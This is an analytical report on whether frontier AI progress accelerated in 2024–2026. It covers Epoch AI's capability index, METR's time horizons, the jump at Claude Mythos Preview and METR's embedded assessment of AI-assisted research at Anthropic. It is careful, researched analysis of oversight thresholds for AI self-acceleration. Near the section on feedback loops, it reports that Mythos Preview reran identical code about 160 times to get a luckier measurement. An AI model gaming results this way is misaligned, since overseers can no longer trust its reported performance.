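One possible reason for the acceleration is that reinforcement learning started from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, used about a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, it estimates between a tenth as much and an equal amount. A developer can raise a small share quickly, but once reinforcement learning takes up much of the compute budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. If this explanation is right, the steep slope reflects a one-time catch-up and should eventually flatten. The ECI frontier had not flattened by June 2026.

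#### More computing per answer

Reasoning models also do more computation for each answer. OpenAI's "Pro" versions do even more, so comparing them with the standard versions released on the same day gives a rough idea of the effect. On the ECI, the Pro version scores 1.8 points higher for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5.

Each difference is small compared with the error bars, but all three are in the same direction. They also affect the trend, because Pro versions set several of the records since late 2025. A developer can gain a few points by letting a model compute for longer, but to raise the slope permanently this way, it would have to keep increasing the computation per answer with each generation.

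#### A slow year followed by a catch-up

GPT-4 was so far ahead in March 2023 that other developers needed about a year to match it. Several companies then passed it within a few months. Some of the acceleration may therefore reflect catch-up after an unusually slow 2023. This explanation fits the acceleration's early timing better than the arrival of reasoning models does. But catch-up should be brief, and the steeper slope lasted at least two years.

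#### AI assistance with research

The timing is evidence against AI assistance as the cause of the break. In April 2024, the longest time horizon of any model was about 9 minutes, meaning that the best model failed about half the time on programming tasks that took a person 9 minutes. Researchers could use such models to complete lines of code or look up a function, but this is unlikely to have nearly doubled the pace of a whole industry. Even o1, at the end of 2024, had a time horizon of only about 40 minutes.

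The slope of the public index can therefore nearly double with little help from AI, so a similar bend in a later trend is not enough to show that AI is speeding up its own development. The argument from timing applies only to the start of the acceleration. By 2026, AI systems were far more capable and may have helped keep the slope from falling back.

### Whether the measures share a flaw

The ECI and METR's time horizons would support each other less if the same flaw distorted both. Both methods fit logistic curves and rely largely on tasks that a computer can grade, and Lewis's objection about tasks that separate models more sharply applies to both.

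The logistic formula alone does not produce a bend, since Epoch AI's WeirdML index uses it and stays straight. A more specific concern is that METR's method assumes a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the line to curve. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

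The frontier was in this range from GPT-4, at about 5 minutes, to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 30 minutes. It left the range at almost exactly the time of the break in METR's trend. But the break was an acceleration, and the distortion would have the opposite effect. If time horizons are easy to extend below 30 minutes, steady improvement in ability would look like fast growth followed by a slowdown.

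METR's published values also seem mostly free of the distortion. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, then rescaled the results to fit METR's chart. The two sets of values were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore works reasonably well as a chart of ability, even where the labels in minutes and hours are misleading. This doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because Nguyen and Fithian assume that every task separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply.

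The human task times are another possible source of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which has been based on these times from the start. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and for 29 percent of the tasks it uses a time supplied by an expert because it has too few valid timings. It then treats each task's time as exact.

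*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. The stable doubling time is reassuring about the overall trend. However, ErnestScribbler did not test the 2024 break separately, or check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth in time horizons is faster than the chart shows.

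Changing the tasks made little difference to most models' results. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks in January 2026, the new estimates generally fell within the error bars of the old ones.

Concerns about which tasks benchmarks include are harder to dismiss. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work because they need to be graded mechanically. Naam converted the ECI frontier of 1 September 2026 into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. The corresponding figures for work inside OpenAI and Google were about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

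A gap of that size does not by itself cast doubt on the acceleration, because if benchmarks overstated every model's time horizon by the same factor, the growth rate would be unaffected. Naam's evidence on growth is more relevant. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Those figures begin two years after the break, so they can't show whether the time horizon for real work began growing faster in 2024.

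### The public trend in 2026

After the break of 2024, the ECI frontier was close to a straight line until at least the middle of 2026. Epoch AI fitted its reasoning line to 13 records, the last of them Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The five most recent records are all within 1.6 points of the line:

| Model | Release | ECI | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
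| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

The public index shows no clear second break in the first half of 2026, although OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster around the start of that period. But a change in the last few months of the series would be hard to see, because the evidence for it would come from only two or three models.

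No model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5 between June and the end of August, and by then the record was almost 3 points below the extended line. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September brought the frontier back to the line. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The extended line was then at about 168, and its 90 percent prediction interval had an upper bound of 174, so the new score looks high but not impossible on the old trend. Part of the gap may come from Epoch AI's change of method that month.

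METR updated its time horizons on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues assessed public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so this description suggests that the existing trend has continued.

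Current models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Finding out whether their judgement is improving more slowly than their coding would require results from several generations of models on the same tasks.

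## The jump at Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its score on Anthropic's index was well above the trend line for earlier Claude models.

The cause of the jump mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A slope ratio of 2 would therefore meet the second condition only if AI, rather than human researchers, had caused it.

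### Anthropic's version of the index

The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, uses the same formula as Epoch AI's index but a different table of scores. The table covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

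Todd heard that Anthropic had also anchored the scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making its scores too high. Such a mistake would not affect a slope ratio.

Anthropic fits each configuration of a model, such as with and without written reasoning, as a separate model. For the trend, it uses each model's best configuration and drops any model that is not on the company's own frontier. This leaves only eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Each score is also based on a small part of the table. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it used 25 evaluations for previous launches.

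Most of the benchmarks are too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score has a wide error bar. Anthropic calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. The bars show how much a score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not how the model would do on other tests.

### Why the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3

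Anthropic fitted a two-piece line to this frontier three times, once with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3.

This range is not a margin of error. Both ratios describe the same high score, divided by different lengths of time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, puts the old trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. (The old slope differs from the earlier figures partly because Anthropic refits the index whenever it adds models.) If the old slope is b, the excess is e and the period is t years, then:

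slope ratio = (b × t + e) / (b × t) = 1 + e / (b × t)

The table shows what this formula gives for four periods if each period begins exactly on the old line. It is an illustration, not Anthropic's calculation.

| Period | Gain on the old trend | Gain including the excess | Points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 | 1.9 |
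| 4 months | 4.5 | 10.3 | 31.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 48.4 | 3.6 |

The two-month row is close to the real gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which was 61 days. Opus 4.5 came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, a gap that alone would give a ratio of 2.2. But a line starting at Opus 4.5 must also fit Opus 4.6. If both Opus models were exactly on the old trend, Opus 4.6 would pull the new line down and reduce the ratio to 1.9, close to Anthropic's lower figure.

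The higher figure depends heavily on the release date. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier with the same score, the two-month ratio of 3.6 would have been 7.1. Companies choose release dates partly for reasons unrelated to research, and Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic describes the error bars on Mythos Preview's score as "quite large". For the later Claude Mythos 5, it published a 95 percent interval of about 4 points on either side. An error of that size would put Mythos Preview's excess between about 2 and 10 points and the two-month ratio between 1.8 and 5.3.

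#### Anthropic's robustness checks

Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain benchmark families and groups of models. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable under these changes, but in the same chapter's conclusion it writes that the degree of the bend "varies significantly" across changes to the data and method. Both statements can be true if the line bent upward in nearly every version but by very different amounts. In that case, the checks are evidence of a bend but not of any particular ratio.

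Anthropic also refitted the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first. It does not report the result. It considers the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and says it does not know whether the steeper trend will continue.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. That conclusion still allows for a smaller effect. If AI had made progress 30 percent faster, it would account for about a third of the increase in slope when the slope ratio is 1.86.

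Outsiders can check the reasoning about timing and part of the reasoning about productivity, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the interviews and the follow-up on early claims.

#### Interviews about the source of the gains

Anthropic interviewed the people who made the advances it could identify as sources of the gains. It concluded that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time, which were older and less capable. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research.

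This is the only one of the four reasons that directly concerns how Anthropic built Mythos Preview, but Anthropic does not estimate how much of the 5.8-point excess the identified advances explain. Asking who made a major advance can also miss AI help that is spread across many small tasks. If AI let every team debug its code faster and run a few more experiments each week, the lead researcher could truthfully say that the main idea was human, even though the team reached it weeks sooner because of AI.

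People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The interviews about Mythos Preview were about something more concrete, because people can usually remember where a particular idea came from better than they can estimate their own productivity. But Anthropic has not published the questions or the number of interviews.

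Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail, but the system card's section on external testing describes the model's performance without giving the reviewers' view of where the gains came from. Some support for Anthropic's explanation came in November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. Outsiders cannot fully check this judgment either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

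#### A measurement that looks backward

The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that produced the model. Any AI help with that work came mostly from earlier models, so the change in slope can't show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research.

But this reasoning shows only that the bend is not evidence that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold. It does not establish what caused the bend. If AI had caused a doubling, Opus 4.6 or its predecessors would have been responsible, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold earlier than it thought, which would be more worrying. The reasoning also implies that the effect of Mythos Preview should appear in later models. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

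#### The weak link from productivity to progress

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculates that this would less than double overall progress. Researchers who write code four times as fast still have to wait for computers to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic estimates that doubling progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

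Outsiders can check the structure of this calculation and try other assumptions, but Anthropic does not publish the value it uses to convert researchers' output into progress. The survey also asked about Mythos Preview, whereas the bend depends on earlier models, which presumably helped less. This strengthens the argument. In February, Anthropic's researchers put the median gain from Opus 4.6 at a factor of 2, according to Todd, who considers this too little to explain the jump.

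#### Early claims that shrank

In the first weeks of internal use, some staff reported that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

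These cases are a good reason to distrust early anecdotes about AI discoveries. They provide little evidence about the bend, because they involve work done with Mythos Preview after it existed. Anthropic also acknowledges a selection bias, since it investigated only claims that the model had done something impressive. That selection would miss routine contributions, which could add up if there were many. Anthropic does not disclose how many claims it examined or what they were about.

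### Other explanations of the jump

#### A larger model

Mythos is a tier above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests it is about five times as large. Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount for this one model. That would bring forward a later gain, and the company could not keep repeating such increases at the same rate.

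A rough calculation suggests that size could account for much of the jump. In Meta's Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by the equivalent of about 7 to 11 points on Epoch AI's public scale. A fivefold increase would then be worth about 5 to 8 points, while Mythos Preview's excess was 5.8. The match is only suggestive, because Anthropic's scale differs from the public one, the Llama models used older training methods, and a model's size is not the same as its training compute. The old trend also already includes part of any increase in compute.

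This explanation is compatible with Anthropic's. The company may have needed new research to train a larger model well, and neither the research nor the extra compute would have required much help from AI.

#### Chance or catching up

A single high score may partly be luck. Anthropic also had room to catch up, since Opus 4.5 had trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the public index. Outside analysts converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale and found it roughly on the industry's trend, so the model can be a jump for Anthropic without being one for the industry.

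The conversion is not independent evidence of how capable Mythos Preview was. As a reply to Todd's post points out, the conversion starts from Anthropic's own scores, so any problem with the internal benchmarks also affects the result.

#### The choice of benchmarks

Mythos Preview improved much more on some tasks than on others. In a test of whether models could exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, it fully succeeded in 72 percent of attempts, compared with less than 1 percent for Opus 4.6. On a task of building a new compiler, the pass rate rose only from 66 to 77 percent. An index with many cybersecurity tests would show a larger jump than one with many compiler tests. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI are internal, so outsiders can't recalculate the score with a different mix.

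Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 was similar on two sets of evaluations, which suggests that the jump does not depend on a few particular tests. The distances from the trend line in the Opus 4.7 card imply a lead of about 4.5 points. When Anthropic later used a smaller set of 11 evaluations, the lead was 4.2 points. This evidence is weaker if the smaller set largely repeats the tests in the earlier one.

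#### General agentic skill

Todd also considers whether models are learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. A model that had mastered these skills on tasks lasting weeks might also handle tasks lasting months. Progress on agentic benchmarks would then keep speeding up, even if AI gave researchers no help.

An external test reported by Anthropic partly fits this explanation. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement the four insights Mythos Preview found. But the task was well defined and its results were easy to check, and Mythos Preview still judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. A reply to Todd's post also questions whether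 skill carries over so easily to longer tasks, since junior programmers who can complete a task lasting several weeks can't necessarily lead a project lasting years.

#### The start of a feedback loop

The dates make it unlikely that the jump at Mythos Preview came mainly from AI making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Opus 4.6 came out only 19 days before Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. Even if they had used Opus 4.6 internally for some weeks before its release, it could have helped with only the later part of the work. Most of the AI help would have come from models weaker than Opus 4.6.

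Even Mythos Preview had weaknesses that limited its use as an independent researcher. In one case, after optimising a piece of code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. Earlier models probably had no better judgment, but they could still have saved researchers time. AI may well have contributed to the jump, then, without being its main cause.

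Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are that the jump was due to chance or catching up, or that it came from an unusually large increase in compute, but does not rule out the others. The size of the jump roughly matches the apparent size of the model, which favours the compute explanation.

### What Opus 4.7 adds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the old trend, within the error bars. Because Mythos Preview had already scored higher, Opus 4.7 was not part of the frontier and did not change the slope ratio.

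Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes the result as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. If a new method or AI assistance had sped up all of Anthropic's work by April, its next Opus model should have benefited too. On this reading, the gap between Mythos Preview and the old trend line is a jump in level, roughly equal to the gain from moving up a tier.

The result counts against the highest slope ratio. If Anthropic's whole range of models had been improving at 4.3 times the old rate since Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 should have been almost 9 points above the trend. But the result does not rule out a smaller change of slope. If the pace had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out, Opus 4.7 would have been only 2.6 points above the trend 70 days later. With an error of about 4 points on either side, a score 1 point above the trend is consistent with both a doubled pace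 and an unchanged one.

The two tiers may also improve at different rates. A company could put its newest methods and most of its extra compute into its largest model first. Its frontier trend would then steepen while its smaller models stayed on the old trend for a time. Opus 4.7 also doesn't show how much Mythos Preview can speed up research, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of it for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out.

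An analyst would need later models from both tiers to distinguish a jump from a change of slope. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, but it considered the evidence inconclusive. Mythos Preview's size alone cannot explain why Opus 5, a later model from the tier below, was also above the trend. The advances behind Mythos Preview may have taken a few months to reach the Opus tier, which would make this a delayed jump. Alternatively, Anthropic's progress may have become faster across its whole range of models.

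## METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

As of July 2026, Anthropic's scores did not show whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or part of a lasting change in the company's pace. METR published its assessment on 5 November, with data on several later models, including some unreleased ones. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. METR calls it highly uncertain and says that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous.

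### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny, their combined work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They reviewed Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the assessment that also lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

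This was more access than METR had expected. But the team could not freely search Anthropic's systems, and the company turned down some requests for data, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). METR also did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its figures for them depend on scores that Anthropic supplied.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

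METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. By the accounts of Bot Mutiny and Radar Digital, the missing material includes:

- detailed estimates of AI's own contribution to developing new models
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- intermediate measures from training
- details of possible bottlenecks
- forecasts for future models

### The measured slope

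The main public evidence on pace is Anthropic's index, the AECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic's progress in the past year would have taken about 23 months at the old pace (interval 18 to 34 months).

The pace in METR's baseline period was already fast. That period starts at about the time the public index steepened in 2024, so the new acceleration is in addition to the 2024 one.

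The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it does not cover the choice of models in the fit. When METR repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, the slope ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Like the choice of S-curve, these assumptions determine how much capability the last few percentage points on a benchmark represent. New models score in this range more often than old ones, so changing the assumptions affects the recent slope most. The problem is getting worse because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

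The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Every version has a steeper slope after October 2025, but the scores alone are not enough to tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling of the pace. METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on evidence it could not publish. That judgement is close to the AECI figure, so the unpublished evidence probably supported the figure more than it changed it.

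### Why the ratio falls to 1.4 for all developers

When METR included models from all developers, the slope ratio was only 1.4. METR offers two readings of the difference.

Anthropic's scores for its older models may have understated their ability. If so, part of the later rise would come from scores becoming more accurate, and the ratio of 1.9 would be too high.

Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Inflating rivals' scores by a constant amount would not change any one company's slope, but it can distort the industry frontier's slope when the record passes from one company to another. For example, if rivals' scores are 3 points too high and the record passes from a rival to Anthropic during the year, the frontier will seem to have gained 3 points less than it did. With an old slope of 15 points a year, this error would lower that year's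 slope ratio by 0.2. If Anthropic does tune less, the ratio of 1.4 is too low.

Catching up could explain part of the gap without either reading, because a company that catches up gains more than the frontier does. Closing a lead of about 3 points, like Gemini 3 Pro's over Claude Opus 4.5, within a year would add about 0.2 to Anthropic's slope ratio and nothing to the industry's.

Anthropic's own slope is the better guide to whether its research has sped up, while the slope for all developers better shows whether the best available AI is improving faster. METR's evidence points to a much smaller change in the slope for all developers. A ratio of 1.4 is also easier to reconcile with Epoch AI's public index, which showed no clear second break in the first half of 2026.

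### A jump or a steeper slope

The unreleased models in METR's graph are hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic's scores jumped at Mythos Preview and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. Mowshowitz writes that a person could argue for that view using public models alone.

The table shows why later models matter so much. A hypothetical company's index rises by 15 points a year until October 2025. The rows show how far above the old trend its best model would then be in three cases.

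| Months after October 2025 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1.9 times as steep from the start | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Jump at month 6, then the old slope | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Jump at month 6, then a slope 1.6 times as steep | 0 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview at about month 6, when all three cases look the same. By month 12, a company that had only jumped would be almost 7 points below one with a steadily steeper slope. That gap is larger than the roughly 4-point error Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5, so even a few late models can be strong evidence against a jump alone. They are much less useful for distinguishing the top row from the bottom row, which differ by only about 2 points at month 12.

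METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees gained access. This puts them on the same timeline as released models, but a fair comparison needs the same kind of date for every model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. If an analyst dated older models by release and the newest ones by internal access, a six-week gap could make a true ratio of 1.7 over one year appear to be 1.9.

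Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate only modestly, to 1.9 from roughly 1.7, the figure Mowshowitz cites from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The difference is well within METR's interval. The added models matter more as evidence that the faster pace lasted beyond Mythos Preview.

#### Outside re-plots of the same scores

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to make several versions of METR's graph with the lines drawn differently. One version left out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and had a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the one before the jump. dprkay thought this version fitted the scores quite well.

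That version assumes that Mythos Preview began to speed up progress as soon as Anthropic's staff had it. But researchers need time to learn how to use a much better model and to finish training new ones. dprkay therefore made another version in which the slope changed ten weeks after staff first had an early version of Mythos Preview, and got a slope ratio of 1.69. If the delay is realistic and the slope had already steepened by the time of Mythos Preview, the cause must be earlier models, such as Opus 4.5, or something other than AI.

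These fits are compatible with METR's rejection of a jump as the sole explanation, but they show that a jump can account for part of the rise that appears as slope in METR's line. In the hypothetical company above, the index gains 28.5 points in a year, 1.9 times the old pace. If 6 of those points came from a one-off jump, the other 22.5 would give a slope ratio of 1.5.

Drawing separate lines for different model tiers raises another problem. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the trend for the remaining models rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The smaller models cannot keep gaining on the larger ones at that rate for long, so one of the slopes has to change. Anthropic may be using Mythos models to train smaller ones (distillation), which would let the smaller models catch up temporarily. But dprkay thinks this explains only part of the gain, because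 Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models are already close to the Mythos line.

dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently. A sequence of lines, each steeper than the one before, would be a sign of compounding. METR's graph has too few points to establish one, and their error bars are wide. dprkay also raises the possibility that the scores are simply noisy, or that the index tends to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

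### How much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI's progress multiplier, the factor by which it raises the pace, would then be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80 percent share, the multiplier would be about 1.2 if the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if the pace had tripled. These figures exclude any help AI already gave during the baseline period, which would make its total effect larger.

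METR cannot have derived the 80 percent figure from the AECI. Its graph has a single slope for the whole year after October 2025, yet METR gives AI a smaller role at the start of that year than at the end. AI's contribution may have grown just as the contribution of other factors shrank, or the pace may have increased during the year by too little for the graph to show. METR needed evidence about how Anthropic's researchers work and what produced each gain to choose between these explanations or reject both.

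#### The public evidence for AI's role

Anthropic allowed METR to publish some of what researchers told it. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that coding a single idea once took a day or two, so researchers left some experiments undone. With AI, they now try far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up progress this way, but this does not show how much better the resulting models are, since many quick experiments lead nowhere.

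METR also cites informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. In October, respondents said that the most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Other public testimony gives different explanations for the speed-up. METR quotes 11 researchers, by dprkay's count, and two of them mention hiring. One thinks it was probably the biggest factor, and the other ranks it in the top two. A third favours a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

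Eleven quotations are too few to estimate AI's share, and researchers may disagree because they work on different parts of training. Still, the published testimony would not suggest a figure as high as 80 percent. Cotra says METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted, so the attribution depends on private evidence far more than the slope does.

#### What ruling out training compute leaves open

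METR's confidence on this point is easier to accept than its estimate of AI's share, because METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute. But its wording can be read in more than one way. dprkay first took it to mean that compute did not cause a jump at Mythos Preview. On a narrower reading, METR rules out only faster growth in compute, so a one-off increase for a larger model remains possible.

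The narrower reading helps explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the usual compute trend while Opus 4.7 was well below it. Overall compute growth would then look normal even though the gap between the models came largely from compute.

Other causes remain possible even if training compute did not grow faster. A larger research staff could speed up progress, and one reply to METR is that more computing power for experiments explains much of the gain.

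#### Assistance without autonomy

The 80 percent refers mainly to AI that helps people do research. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggest such contributions could come soon.

The assessment is evidence that AI speeds up research, but weaker evidence that the effect will keep growing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly METR looked for them or how close any came to being serious. Radar Digital notes that the assessment does not demonstrate continuous, autonomous self-improvement.

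### METR's reasons for doubt

METR says the true acceleration could be greater than it estimates if AI is closer to automating research than METR thinks, or smaller if factors other than AI matter more.

The historical pace may also be a poor baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which lowers the average that METR compares with the past year. If the company progressed at half its normal pace for 6 of the roughly 19 months in the baseline period, the average would be 16 percent below normal, and a slope ratio of 1.9 against that average would be 1.6 against the normal pace. Improvements that arrived late could also have raised scores after October 2025, which would make the change in pace look even larger.

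This objection is more about how large the acceleration was than whether it happened, since a slow stretch would have to be long or severe to explain a ratio of 1.9 by itself. But a slow stretch combined with a jump at Mythos Preview could explain a large part of the change.

METR is also uncertain how well benchmark results reflect wider real-world capability. The evidence is strongest for tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results, and part of research is hard to specify in this way. A model that becomes twice as good at running experiments may be no better at deciding which experiment to run next.

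### Relying on evidence that readers cannot see

METR kept sole control over its methods and conclusions. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

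Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. The split could be relevant to the causes of the acceleration, since a company can speed up capability research by moving compute away from safety work. Bot Mutiny does not report that Anthropic did this, and METR's findings do not address it.

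Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. He acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them on commercial and safety grounds, saying the details could help other labs go faster.

METR recorded this justification without endorsing it, and wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa considers the speed-up less important than the lack of public evidence and the delay before outsiders learn of progress inside the company. If AI shortens the time between generations of models, the same delay leaves outsiders further behind.

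dprkay has a more specific complaint. METR's trend lines encourage readers to see a change of slope, although almost none of the relevant data is available for comparison. dprkay does not accuse METR of acting in bad faith.

There are some grounds for trusting METR's judgement. Anthropic could remove evidence but not rewrite the conclusions. Mowshowitz also reports that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People are less likely to read a conclusion into ambiguous data when it goes against their expectations.

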